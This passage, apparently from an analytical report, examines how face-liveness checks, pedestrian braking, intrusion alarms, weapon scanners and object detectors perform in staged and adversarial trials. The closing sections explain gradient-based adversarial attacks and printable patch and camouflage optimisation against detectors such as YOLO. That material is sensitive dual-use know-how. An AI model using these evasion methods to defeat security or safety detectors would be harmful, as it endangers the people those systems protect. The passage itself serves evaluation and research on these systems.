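Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, looked more closely at when systems reject genuine users. They photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to flag about 1% of genuine users. In good office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine stayed below 3% on all three phones, but one of the other two flagged as many as 44% of people.

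In near darkness, only one system kept its BPCER, the share of genuine users wrongly flagged as attacks, below 3% on all three phones. Another system, which had made no errors in office light, flagged 66% of genuine users with an iPhone, 38% with a Google Pixel and 4% with a Samsung Galaxy. The typical BPCER, estimated with a statistical model that allowed for differences between systems and phones, was 1.4% in office light and 5.4% in low light.

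When volunteers used an app that took the picture automatically, four of the nine systems stayed below 3%, and the typical BPCER was 2.8%. These results may also reflect the warmer, more frontal light in this part of the trial and the app's cropping of faces, which differed between phones.

Howard and colleagues tested no attacks on these systems, but they explain how the results could affect security. Nearly all users of a working system are genuine, so its owner hears far more complaints about false rejections than about successful fraud. If poor lighting, such as in a bedroom, causes false rejections, the owner may loosen the threshold to reduce them. This would let more attacks through, including those using masks, even in good light.

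### What RIVR found

The most recent trial began its presentation-attack phase in August 2025, with six active and 12 passive systems. According to Paravision, 645 volunteers took part, using the same three models of phone. The facility published the results with aliases for the systems, such as PAD-A2 for an active system and PAD-P9 for a passive one. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* summarises the results.

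| | Active (6 systems) | Passive (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Met at least the minimum standard for APCER | 3 | 1 |
| Met at least the minimum standard for BPCER | 2 | 8 |

Most passive systems rarely rejected genuine users but let too many attacks through. Half of the active systems met the standard for stopping attacks, but only two kept false rejections below the 5% limit. The sample of six is small, so these results are weak evidence about active and passive systems in general.

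PAD-P9 was the only passive system to meet the APCER standard. It missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected less than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds on average. PAD-A5, the only active system to meet every standard, missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. PAD-A2 accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

Whether PAD-A2 or PAD-P9 is better depends on how common fraud is. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a bank account, ten of whom are impostors making one attempt each. At PAD-A2's rates, the bank would stop all ten and turn away about 600 genuine applicants. At PAD-P9's rates, it would turn away at most 50 genuine applicants and have an 84% chance of stopping all ten impostors. If there were 1,000 impostors instead, PAD-P9 would let about 17 through, and a bank that lost a lot of money on each might choose PAD-A2 despite the extra complaints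 from genuine applicants.

A 1.7% APCER in RIVR may also reflect a stricter measure than it appears to. The vendor Incode explains that RIVR publishes the rate for the worst attack subtype within the worst class, not an average. By that measure, the system in the example above would have scored 100% because of the silicone masks, instead of the 1% that pooling gave.

This rule would help to explain the results of the company Aware, which entered one system of each kind. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company says that its passive system stopped every class C attack, the most demanding kind. The system still missed the APCER standard, so it must have failed on a less demanding attack. Aware's active system stopped every class A and class B attack, but apparently class C kept it from meeting all the standards. Passing a higher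 level of certification therefore can't stand in for passing the lower ones, because a product that resists more demanding attacks does not necessarily resist less demanding ones.

Four systems stopped every attack in the previous year's trial, but comparing its published results with RIVR's doesn't show whether products got worse or attackers got better. The two trials had different entrants, and the facility may have changed its attacks. Aliases were also reassigned, so PAD-P9 was a product from ID R&D in 2024 and one from Paravision in 2025.

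### Whether certified products did worse

A certificate would be a poor guide for buyers if products that passed iBeta's tests then let attacks through in RIVR. Three vendors have said enough about their results to make a rough comparison possible, although all three are describing their own products:

- Identy.io, in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), identifies its product as PAD-A2 and reports 0% for both APCER and BPCER at iBeta's Levels 1 and 2. In RIVR its APCER was again 0%, but its BPCER was about 6%.
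- Paravision reports 0% for both at Level 2. In RIVR its product, PAD-P9, had an APCER of 1.7%.
- Incode reports 0% for both at Level 3, the highest. In RIVR its passive system had the second-lowest APCER of the 12 but missed the standard. Paravision puts the runner-up's APCER at about eight times its own, which would be around 14%.

Each product did worse in RIVR on at least one measure. But no product can improve on the zero in its certificate, so a second test could only match that result or be worse. The tests also used different attacks, and perhaps different software. Incode passed Level 3 two to three months after the RIVR evaluation and says it had kept improving its models, so its certificate and its RIVR result may describe different versions of the product.

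The gap for Identy.io is easier to interpret because it concerns genuine users. If iBeta followed the same procedure as with Iris ID, it made 50 genuine presentations per species, with volunteers who knew they were in a laboratory test. RIVR involved several hundred people of varied backgrounds. A difference of six percentage points between the two tests is not surprising, given how poor light and a change of phone affected the systems that Howard and colleagues tested.

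Because the results are anonymous, they don't show how well certification protects systems across the field. The companies behind seven of the 18 entries are known, but they are unlikely to be typical, since a vendor with a poor result has little reason to come forward. Eleven of the 12 passive systems missed the APCER standard. If most of those 11 held certificates at the time of the trial, certification would look like weak protection, but no public count exists. The facility could provide that count without naming vendors by marking which aliases held a certificate for the version it tested.

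### Attacks that are not on the list

The standard gives face recognition testers three things that the Marines' game with DARPA's robot lacked: a count of attempts, a corresponding test on genuine users and a way to compare products. But testers who follow it are unlikely to discover attacks they didn't expect. A test of five species of attack can precisely measure a product's performance against those five, but may reveal nothing about a sixth. Ngan and colleagues describe the range of possible attacks as open-ended and limited only by the attacker's effort and ingenuity.

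Certification tests still give testers some room to adapt their attacks. ISO/IEC recommend that testers work iteratively to find fakes that succeed, and iBeta's testers could see the device's answer after every attempt. They could have adjusted a mask or changed how they held it, though Borgstrom doesn't say whether they did. NIST instead tested algorithms on attacks recorded beforehand, so its evaluation was an accuracy test and not red-teaming.

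Adapting a mask is also easier than thinking of an attack that doesn't use one. A laboratory that has to make a fixed number of attacks has little reason to spend hours collecting new ideas, as Petrelli and colleagues did with their product designers. If it did, it would also struggle to compare products fairly, because the last product would be tested with attacks that weren't tried on the first.

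The standard defines an attack broadly. As NIST quotes it, an attack can use "human characteristics" as well as an artefact, which would seem to cover a child trying to look older for an age check. But a product's certificate covers only the specific types of attack that the laboratory tried.

The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device, not the security of the whole system. It therefore excludes injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a video directly into the software, often through a program that imitates a camera. Ngan and colleagues call these attacks a particular concern on personal devices, where an app can't readily distinguish such a program from a real camera. An APCER of 0% is not evidence that a system resists injection attacks, which a fraudster may well try after finding that masks don't work.

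## Staged trials of cars, intruder detection and weapon screening

A staged trial shows whether the car brakes or the alarm sounds, while a spoofing test of face recognition ends earlier, when the software accepts or rejects a face. Testers can also repeat a staged scene, which nobody appears to have done in the Marines' game with DARPA's robot.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Many new cars brake on their own when their software detects a pedestrian ahead. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite earlier research finding that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%, but not on unlit roads at night, where the risk of a fatal crash is highest. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, tested whether clothes that help drivers see pedestrians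 at night also help the software detect them.

The tests covered three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three use at least one forward-facing camera to detect pedestrians, and two also use radar. An adult-sized dummy crossed the road while each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph), on course to hit it unless the system braked. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Lamps lit the crosswalk to 10 lux, to the federally recommended 20 lux, or not at all. The dummy started from either side of the road. These variations made 24 conditions with low-beam headlights. Two more conditions combined high beams with black clothes.

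Each car made up to three runs per condition, but the testers stopped after two if the car barely slowed in both or came to a near or full stop in both. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in one of 53. The Mazda cut its speed by 41% on average, compared with 22% for the Honda, and slower impacts tend to cause less severe injuries.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each outfit. These are the figures for low beams:

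| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
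| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy in reflective strips. At 20 lux, both cars braked for the dummy in plain black clothes, so their systems were working, but adding the strips to the same clothes removed the response. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called this a blind spot. The jacket's effect was less consistent. The Honda did not respond to it, but on a dark road the Mazda braked harder for the jacket than for black clothes.

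Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Each percentage is an average over four or five runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. The table is therefore weak evidence that a Honda detects a person in white better at 10 lux than at 20.

The Subaru was the best of the three cars, but its only collision, with a test pedestrian in reflective strips, may have been a worse failure than IIHS's announcement suggests. The announcement states that the car slowed by more than 80% in that run. But Kidd and Spivey report an average speed reduction of 98% over all 53 runs, and if the car stopped completely in the other 52, it can't have slowed by much more than 20% in the one that failed. IIHS probably mistook the 82% in the table, an average over several runs, for the result of the failed run.

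Nobody knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate segments instead of a whole person. They also note that road workers wear strips on bright fluorescent material, not on black, and that this clothing might not cause the problem. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes tests of roadside assistance crews' high-visibility clothing by AAA, the American motoring organisation. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. This result makes it less likely that black cloth was the whole explanation, and confirms that the effect varies between cars.

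Streetsblog USA (2025) reports that Honda called the testing non-standard. That is accurate, but the standard test would not have found the problem. IIHS normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance against them. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly. Certificates for face recognition have the same weakness.

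The study also tested only how the cars respond when the driver does nothing. On a real road, a pedestrian gets hit only if both the driver and the car fail to stop. Suppose drivers overlook 20% of people in black and 5% of people in reflective strips, and the braking system stops in time for half of the overlooked people in black but for none of those in strips. Cars would hit 10% of the people in black and 5% of the people in strips, so wearing the strips would still be safer. Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should keep advising people to wear reflective clothing at night.

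### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, tested cars against a wall painted to look like the road ahead, an idea taken from the Wile E. Coyote cartoons. *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025), from the radio station 98.7 The River, reports that a Tesla Model Y, which relied on cameras, hit the wall at 40 mph. A Lexus with lidar made by Luminar stopped in time. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so it detects a wall whatever is painted on it. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the Tesla also failed to detect a child-sized dummy in simulated bad conditions.

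One collision shows that the failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, a tester would have to repeat the approach many times. To show that the painting caused the collision, the tester would also need runs at a plain wall of the same size, because a car that hit that wall too would have a more general problem with walls.

Lidar is the obvious explanation for why the Lexus performed differently, but the two cars also differed in make and software. The result doesn't show that every car without lidar would crash, because a camera system could in principle detect that a flat picture doesn't change as a real road does when the car gets closer.

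Which software was driving also matters. The radio station calls the Tesla "self-driving", while the OECD entry calls the system Autopilot, Tesla's name for a driver-assistance feature that requires the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla has sold more than one such system and updates them by download. Anyone repeating the test would have to record which system was on, its version, and whether it was still engaged at impact, because a driver can switch it off by braking or turning the wheel. Repeating the test with newer software or cameras would in effect test a different product, so even if that car stopped, Rober's result would still stand for the car he used.

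Rober's wall was a deliberate trick, like a doctored traffic sign or a cone on the bonnet of a driverless car, and he picked it because it seemed likely to work. Hardly any driver will ever meet a painted wall across a road, so even a car that failed the test every time would be scarcely more dangerous as a result. The IIHS study is a far more useful guide to what could hurt someone, because people wear reflective strips every night, often while standing in traffic. The wall is better evidence of how a system works, since a car that drives into it at full speed has evidently given the picture more weight than any other cue to distance.

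### Actors who walk, crawl and roll

Testers of intruder alarms staged deceptions long before cars could brake automatically for pedestrians. They have someone crawl to a fence because a real intruder may do the same to avoid notice.

The Home Office's i-LIDS benchmark includes video of staged intrusions. For the scenario set in a strip between two fences, the index lists nine ways of moving: walking, walking with a ladder, running, a creeping walk, a crouching walk, a crouching run, crawling, dragging the body and rolling like a log. It also records whether one or two people approach, whether they head straight or diagonally towards the fence, and the light and weather. The footage includes possible causes of false alarms, such as foxes, rabbits, bats, insects on the lens and shadows falling through the fence. A later part of the benchmark, for thermal and infrared cameras, adds swimmers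 and boats approaching a jetty.

The Home Office recorded about 24 hours of footage for each of three datasets. It gave two to developers and kept the third secret. Manufacturers tested their systems on the public footage and could apply for an official evaluation if the combined score for recall and precision was at least 0.7. The Home Office then played the secret footage into the system as a video signal and logged its alarms, ignoring the first five minutes of each sequence. The pass mark was considerably higher than 0.7, but the Home Office never published it.

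This procedure tests the alarm rule as well as the model, but not the camera or its connection. Mahendrarajah (2011), in *Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video*, notes that manufacturers had earned their approvals on uncompressed video, and examines how compression affects an approved system's detection rate. A site that compresses its video to save bandwidth or storage is using the product under conditions the approval didn't cover.

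The official score also pools all nine ways of moving, so a system can fail completely on one of them without this being apparent from the score. The same is true of a pooled APCER and one type of fake. The index labels each event by manner of approach, so a manufacturer could easily use the public footage to calculate a separate detection rate for one manner, such as log rolls, but a buyer who saw only the approval would not know if the system missed every roll.

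### Thirty runs for each approach

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with a test field for perimeter alarms in New Mexico, reports detection separately for each way an intruder approaches. *Design and Evaluation of the ReKon* (Dabling, Andersen and McLaughlin, 2013) describes tests of a prototype fence that combined several kinds of sensor. The evaluation wasn't independent, because the manufacturer paid for the work and its subsidiary employed one of the authors, but it reports many failures.

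The team first defined the intruder as someone who might walk, run, crawl on their belly or crawl on hands and feet. One of the sensors was a commercial video system, set to raise an alarm when it classified something near the fence as a person or a vehicle. The testers wore clothes that stood out to different degrees from the tan soil. They worked only by day because the night-time lighting had broken down. The table gives their results for straight approaches with the camera in colour mode:

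| Approach | Clothing | Detected | Probability of detection (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | dark green | 30 of 30 | 91% |
| Run | dark green | 29 of 30 | 85% |
| Belly crawl | dark green | 4 of 30 | 5% |
| Belly crawl | white | 10 of 10 | 73% |
| Hands-and-feet crawl | dark green | 1 of 10 | 1% or less |
| Hands-and-feet crawl | white | 1 of 10 | 1% or less |

The last column may look wrong, since the system detected every walker but scored only 91%. In training notes, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) explains that its probability of detection is a lower confidence bound, meaning roughly the lowest true rate that is still consistent with the results. A system that detects 90% of walkers would detect 30 in a row only about 4% of the time, so after 30 successes the true rate is probably above 90%. The exact bound is the value of *p* for which

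*p*³⁰ = 0.05

which is 90.5%. Thirty successes don't justify a higher claim, however good the sensor may be.

The bound depends on the number of runs as well as on the sensor. The fence also had infrared beams, which detected everyone who crawled through them. Their bound was 93% for belly crawls after 40 runs, but 86% for hands-and-feet crawls because the team made only 20 runs. Salesmen mentioned in the training notes claim a 97% probability of detection. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a tester would need 99 runs without a miss.

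The same arithmetic applies to the IIHS study. If the Honda made two runs in each of the six conditions with reflective strips, it failed to slow in all twelve. Its true rate of slowing for that dummy in those conditions is then probably below 22%. Twelve runs can therefore establish a serious blind spot, although certifying a good sensor would take far more.

In Sandia's ten test runs with a tester in white crawling on hands and feet, the tester stood up at the end to walk back, and in nine of them the system then raised an alarm. These alarms served as an accidental control, showing that the system was working and had the tester in view. Dabling and colleagues attribute the misses to the software's difficulty in classifying a crawling figure. White clothes solved this problem for belly crawls but made no difference for crawling on hands and feet.

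A fence with several sensors can still work well if one of them performs poorly. A seismic sensor in the ground detected all 35 belly crawls that passed close to it, and the infrared beams detected all 40 that crossed them. When the team tried to defeat the whole system, at least one sensor responded every time. However, the team tried most methods only a few times, and Dabling and colleagues say they had too little data to calculate the whole system's probability of detection.

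Using more sensors also produces more alarms. During 99 days of monitoring, the sensors together produced nearly nine alarms a day that no intruder had caused or that nobody could explain. The video system produced few of these, most of them caused by rabbits. The total leaves out 383 alarms from a vibration sensor on the fence, which the team blamed on a badly fastened sign moving in the wind.

Sandia has more recently tried to reduce such alarms without losing detections. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) reports that an algorithm for combining commercial sensors improved detection and cut nuisance alarms in five of six test settings, all but a water intake. Sandia helped develop the algorithm, so an independent test would be useful.

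These trials take a lot of work. A 2007 presentation by Sandia National Laboratories criticises the usual method of 30 tests for being labour-intensive and pass/fail. A Sandia test plan for an indoor sensor has testers of small and large stature approach it along 36 lines. The plan calls for 21 sets of these lines at a crawl, or 756 crawls, and the same number of walks at each of two speeds. The testers get a map of where the sensor detects a crawling person, which they can compare with the area that the manufacturer advertises, but they could not do this for every trick that a group of Marines might think of.

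### Weapon screening and the guard

At a checkpoint, the sensor may fail to capture a weapon, the software may fail to flag it, or a guard may overlook it or let the person carrying it through. A test that records only whether the weapon got past can't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. For example, more training for guards won't help if the weapon never appears on their screen.

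*Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues, 2014), the best-known academic test of an airport scanner, examined the Rapiscan Secure 1000, an X-ray machine that US airports used from 2009 until 2013. According to the team's summary, RadSec's *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, the researchers tested a real machine in the laboratory and managed to hide guns, knives and imitation explosives from its operator. Even a perfectly attentive operator would have missed these items, because they could not be made out in the image.

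The researchers also found that an attacker who tampered with the software on the operator's console could conceal any kind of contraband. This is a weakness in computer security that even perfect scanner images wouldn't fix.

Mowery and colleagues conclude that the scanner gave weak protection against "adaptive adversaries". Their test was red-teaming in the narrow sense, so it doesn't estimate how many weapons the scanner would have revealed on people who had never studied it, and most people carrying weapons may not have. The team describes its study as the first independent evaluation of the scanner. Airports had already stopped using the scanner when the study appeared.

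The American company Evolv sells weapon scanners that use AI software. Gizmodo reports that about 800 schools in 40 states use its Evolv Express scanner. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about how well the scanner detects weapons and ignores harmless belongings. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* describes one incident from the complaint. In 2022 a seven-inch knife passed through a school's scanner undetected, and someone later used it in a stabbing. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity.

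The FTC's complaint is an allegation, and the case was headed for a settlement, so there is no court finding about the scanner's accuracy. The complaint is also not a controlled trial, and one missed knife doesn't give a miss rate, since nobody knows how many other knives went through the scanners or how many of them the scanners caught. It is more useful as evidence that buyers lacked a published trial with known weapons and ordinary school bags, which would have let schools judge the scanners for themselves before signing. The proposed order would bar Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons, and ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* adds that certain schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

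The complaint also alleges that the scanners flagged harmless items. If a scanner flags 10% of pupils in a school of 1,000, guards have to check about 100 pupils every morning. If one pupil a year brings a knife, the guards would make some 18,000 fruitless checks for each knife, and they would probably become less careful. Sandia National Laboratories calls this the "cry wolf" syndrome and warns that nuisance alarms can degrade detection.

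Raising the sensitivity can therefore make a checkpoint worse. The checkpoint stops a weapon only if the scanner flags it and the guard then finds it. Suppose the scanner flags 80% of weapons and the guard finds 90% of those, so that the checkpoint stops 72%. A more sensitive setting might flag 90% of weapons but cause so many extra false alarms that the guard finds only 70% of the flagged weapons. The checkpoint would then stop only 63%. To detect this, testers would have to run the test at a busy time, with guards who didn't know about it, and record both whether the scanner flagged each planted weapon and what the guard did next.

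### What a complete product reveals, and for how long

Some of the problems in these trials would never show up in a test of a model on stored images, or in a score such as mean average precision. At Sandia, the setting sun blinded a camera and a loose sign kept triggering the fence alarm. Switching the video system's camera from colour to monochrome cut its average response time to a running intruder from 638 to 230 milliseconds. A runner can cover nearly two metres in those 408 milliseconds, about the width of the zone the system was guarding.

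A trial of a complete product seldom reveals which part failed. When the Honda didn't slow for the reflective jacket, its software may have not detected the dummy at all, detected it with a confidence score below the threshold, or recognised it too late to brake. Honda could presumably find out from the system's internal data, but a tester on the track sees only that the car didn't slow. The remedy depends on the cause. Lowering a threshold is much easier than retraining a model, and neither would help if the camera hadn't captured a usable picture.

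Results also go out of date. AASHTO Journal reports that in AAA's night-time tests, pedestrian braking systems avoided no collisions in 2019 but 60% of them in 2025. The 2019 result now badly understates how well new cars perform, though it may still be accurate for the 2019 cars that people are driving today. The IIHS results will age in the same way, and may already be wrong for the newest Hondas and Mazdas but still right for many of those that road workers encounter at night.

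Buyers can't safely assume, as they could with older machines, that a car or scanner in use is the same as the one tested. A software update can change what it detects without visibly changing the hardware, and so can a new setting, as when school officials turned up the sensitivity of the Evolv scanner. An update that fixes one blind spot may also create another, so a manufacturer that trains its software to recognise reflective strips should repeat the runs with black and white clothes. Kidd and Spivey identify the cars they tested by model and year, but not by software version, so the owner of a 2023 CR-V that has since been updated can't tell whether the results still apply.

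## Digital attacks, and what happens when they are built

A digital adversarial test needs only a model and some stored images. A computer can try hundreds of changes to a picture in the time a volunteer takes to crawl to a fence, and Sandia's plan for testing one indoor sensor called for 756 crawls. But an attack that works on image data often works less well, or not at all, once somebody prints it and puts it in front of a camera. This loss is called the digital-to-physical gap, and its size varies widely between studies.

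### How a gradient attack works

An attacker who wants to hide a person in a photograph from a detector first chooses a loss, which is a number for an algorithm to reduce. The simplest loss is the detector's confidence that the photograph contains a person. The algorithm calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then brightens or darkens each pixel slightly, whichever lowers the loss, and repeats the process on the altered image. A limit on the total change to each pixel keeps the picture looking much the same to a person.

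One step of this process is

*x*′ = clip(*x* − *a* · sign(∇*L*(*x*)))

where *x* is the image, *L* the loss and *a* the size of the step. The sign function keeps the direction of each pixel's gradient and ignores its size, and clip pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, distinguish the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, from projected gradient descent, which takes many. Repetition helps because the best direction changes as the image does.

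A toy detector shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight and adds the results to get a score *s*. It converts the score to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A photograph of a person scores 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01.

The gradient of this detector's score is just its list of weights. The attacker therefore darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, that is a change of about five levels, which few people would notice. But the score falls by

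10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

so the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.50, and a system that reports only detections above 0.5 misses the person.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel out, so the score typically changes by only about 0.02 and the confidence by 0.002. The attack is a hundred times stronger because all 10,000 changes push the score the same way, and it weakens if anything disturbs that pattern of changes.

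Printing the altered picture and photographing the print would distort the alterations. If only 40% of their effect survives, the score falls by 0.8 instead of 2, the confidence is 0.77, and the detector still finds the person. To bring the confidence back down to 0.50, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.05. If the detection threshold were 0.25, the score would have to fall by 3.1, so the attack would fail even without the losses from printing and photographing.

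### From an image file to a printed pattern

Several things weaken a printed attack. A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and shadows and folds change how the pattern looks. A faraway camera also blends neighbouring parts of the pattern into one pixel. If an attack brightens one point by 0.02 and darkens the point beside it by 0.02, the changes cancel out. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, try to avoid this loss by building their patterns from larger blocks of a single colour.

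Attackers can also allow for these losses in advance. The optimiser looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

E[*S*(*x*, *p*, *t*)] + *λN*(*p*)

where *S* is the detection score when the pattern appears in scene *x* under viewing conditions *t*, such as a particular angle, distance and lighting. E stands for the average over many scenes and conditions, which the computer samples at random. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformations. *N* is a penalty for unprintable colours, and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts.

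Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, calculate the penalty by taking each pixel of the pattern, finding the nearest colour that the printer can produce, and adding up the distances:

*N*(*p*) = Σᵢ min ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖, over all printable colours *c*

Many researchers add another penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, since cameras and printers handle smooth patterns better. They usually drop the strict limit on how far each pixel can change. A printed patch can be as garish as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the scene.

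An optimiser that minimises the average detection score can select a pattern that hides its wearer from fewer directions. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5. One pattern gives its wearer a score of 0.40 from the front and 0.45 from the side, so it works from both directions. Another gives 0.10 from the front and 0.70 from the side, so it works only from the front. The optimiser selects the second pattern because its average is lower, at 0.40 against 0.425.

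Most work on this method dates from 2016 to 2020. Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017, to fool software that classifies whole images. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that hid the person holding it from a detector, and in 2020 Xu and colleagues put a pattern on a T-shirt and modelled how the cloth deforms. Some researchers were sceptical from the start. Bagley and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues, which found that such attacks carried over poorly to real conditions. Its title says there is "no need to worry" about them in autonomous vehicles.

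### A pattern on a full-sized car

Di and colleagues measured the gap with a Peugeot 307 covered in printed film. They call their study, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle. Earlier researchers had mostly used simulations, scale models, or stickers and strips on real vehicles.

In earlier work, an optimiser had designed the pattern for a different car in a simulation, to defeat the detector YOLOv3. The team matched the doors, roof and other parts of the simulated car to those of the Peugeot, rescaled each piece of the pattern and blended the seams. The pattern was only large enough for a 1:24 model, so a neural network filled in detail for printing at full size. The film left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered.

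The team took 394 photographs outdoors by day, some before wrapping the car and some after. A photographer walked round the car at two distances, with it facing north, south, east and west in turn, and also took pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up. The detectors were standard versions trained on everyday photographs, with a confidence threshold of 0.25. The table compares their miss rates on the car with those in the simulation and on a scale model.

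| Detector | Simulation: plain → camouflaged | Scale model: plain → camouflaged | Real car: plain → camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

YOLOv5's miss rate rose by 31 percentage points in the simulation and 13 on the real car, so about 43% of the effect carried over, close to the figure in the toy example. The share was 17% for YOLOv8 and 5% for RT-DETR. Di and colleagues suggest that RT-DETR was less affected because it relies more on an object's whole shape than on local texture. That explanation fits the results on the real car but not those in the simulation, where RT-DETR's miss rate rose the most of the three.

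The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured, because the baselines were so different. YOLOv5 missed the plain car in 29% of simulated images but only 4% of real ones. The camouflage doubled its misses in the simulation and more than quadrupled them on the real car, so the attack grew stronger in relative terms. But the absolute rate matters most to someone trying to hide a car, and YOLOv5 still found the wrapped Peugeot 83% of the time.

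The cause of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. The pattern was made for a car of a different shape, so the results combine the effects of printing and weather with those of a poor fit. A pattern optimised for the Peugeot might have done better. Also, about a week passed between the two sets of photographs while the film was being made and fitted, and the light and camera positions changed.

Two older detectors give a rough idea of how much such changes can affect the miss rate. SSD's miss rate fell from 14.1% on the plain car to 12.7% on the wrapped one, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 13.6% to 10.4%. Unless the pattern made the car easier for them to detect, something else about the second session must have lowered their miss rates by up to about three percentage points. RT-DETR's rise of 2.5 points is no larger than that, so it may not be due to the camouflage. YOLOv5's rise of 13 points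 is much harder to explain by differences between the sessions.

The scale-model results do not fit the progressive decline in the attack's effect that Di and colleagues describe from simulation to scale model to real car. YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with the camouflage than without it, while RT-DETR missed the camouflaged scale model about as often as the camouflaged car in the simulation.

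The pattern did disrupt YOLOv5 on the scale model in another way, by lowering its precision, the share of its boxes that were right, from 97% to 45%. If precision and the miss rate were measured at the same threshold, the detector went from about 2 false boxes per 100 model cars to about 97. Some of these may have been in the right place with the wrong label, since the team saw detectors label the real car as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. For an operator who wants to count cars, this would be a serious failure that the miss rate doesn't show.

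The experiments in other conditions are harder to interpret. In 200 photographs taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car 7.6% of the time and SSD never missed it. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine detail. But SSD missed even the plain car in 14.1% of the daytime photographs, so the car was probably easier to detect in the evening photographs for some other reason. Evening photographs of the plain car would have helped to show which explanation is right.

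The team also took 26 photographs of the car from a drone, in which detectors labelled it a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. The camouflage may well work better from above, because the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels are out of sight. But the team gives no miss rate for these photographs and no comparison with the plain car from the same height. A detector trained on everyday photographs might also mislabel the plain car from that angle.

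### Designs that failed

As with improvised exercises, failures tend to go unreported, so the published studies probably make the gap look smaller than it is. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post by a researcher at the American technology company Two Six Technologies, is an exception. It describes two designs that hid a person from a detector in simulation but failed when the researcher built them.

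In the first, an optimiser chose where to put small squares of coloured duct tape on a person's clothes. The simulation showed every square facing the camera, in even light. On a real body, the tape followed the curves and fell into shadow. Applying the tape was also tedious, because the design needed about 70 squares.

The researcher then tried larger, stiffer pieces that should have stayed flat, made from cardboard and face masks covered in tape. They were hard to keep in place and facing the camera, and errors in angle and lighting again ruined the attack. For the final paper, published by the optics society SPIE, the researcher took what the post calls "a completely different route" and used everyday items to make vision models fail.

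Both failed designs were printable by the formula above, since tape comes in a fixed set of colours. They failed because of the viewing conditions. Averaging over angles and lighting helps only if the simulated conditions resemble the real ones, and a flat square pasted onto a photograph doesn't curve as it would around an arm.

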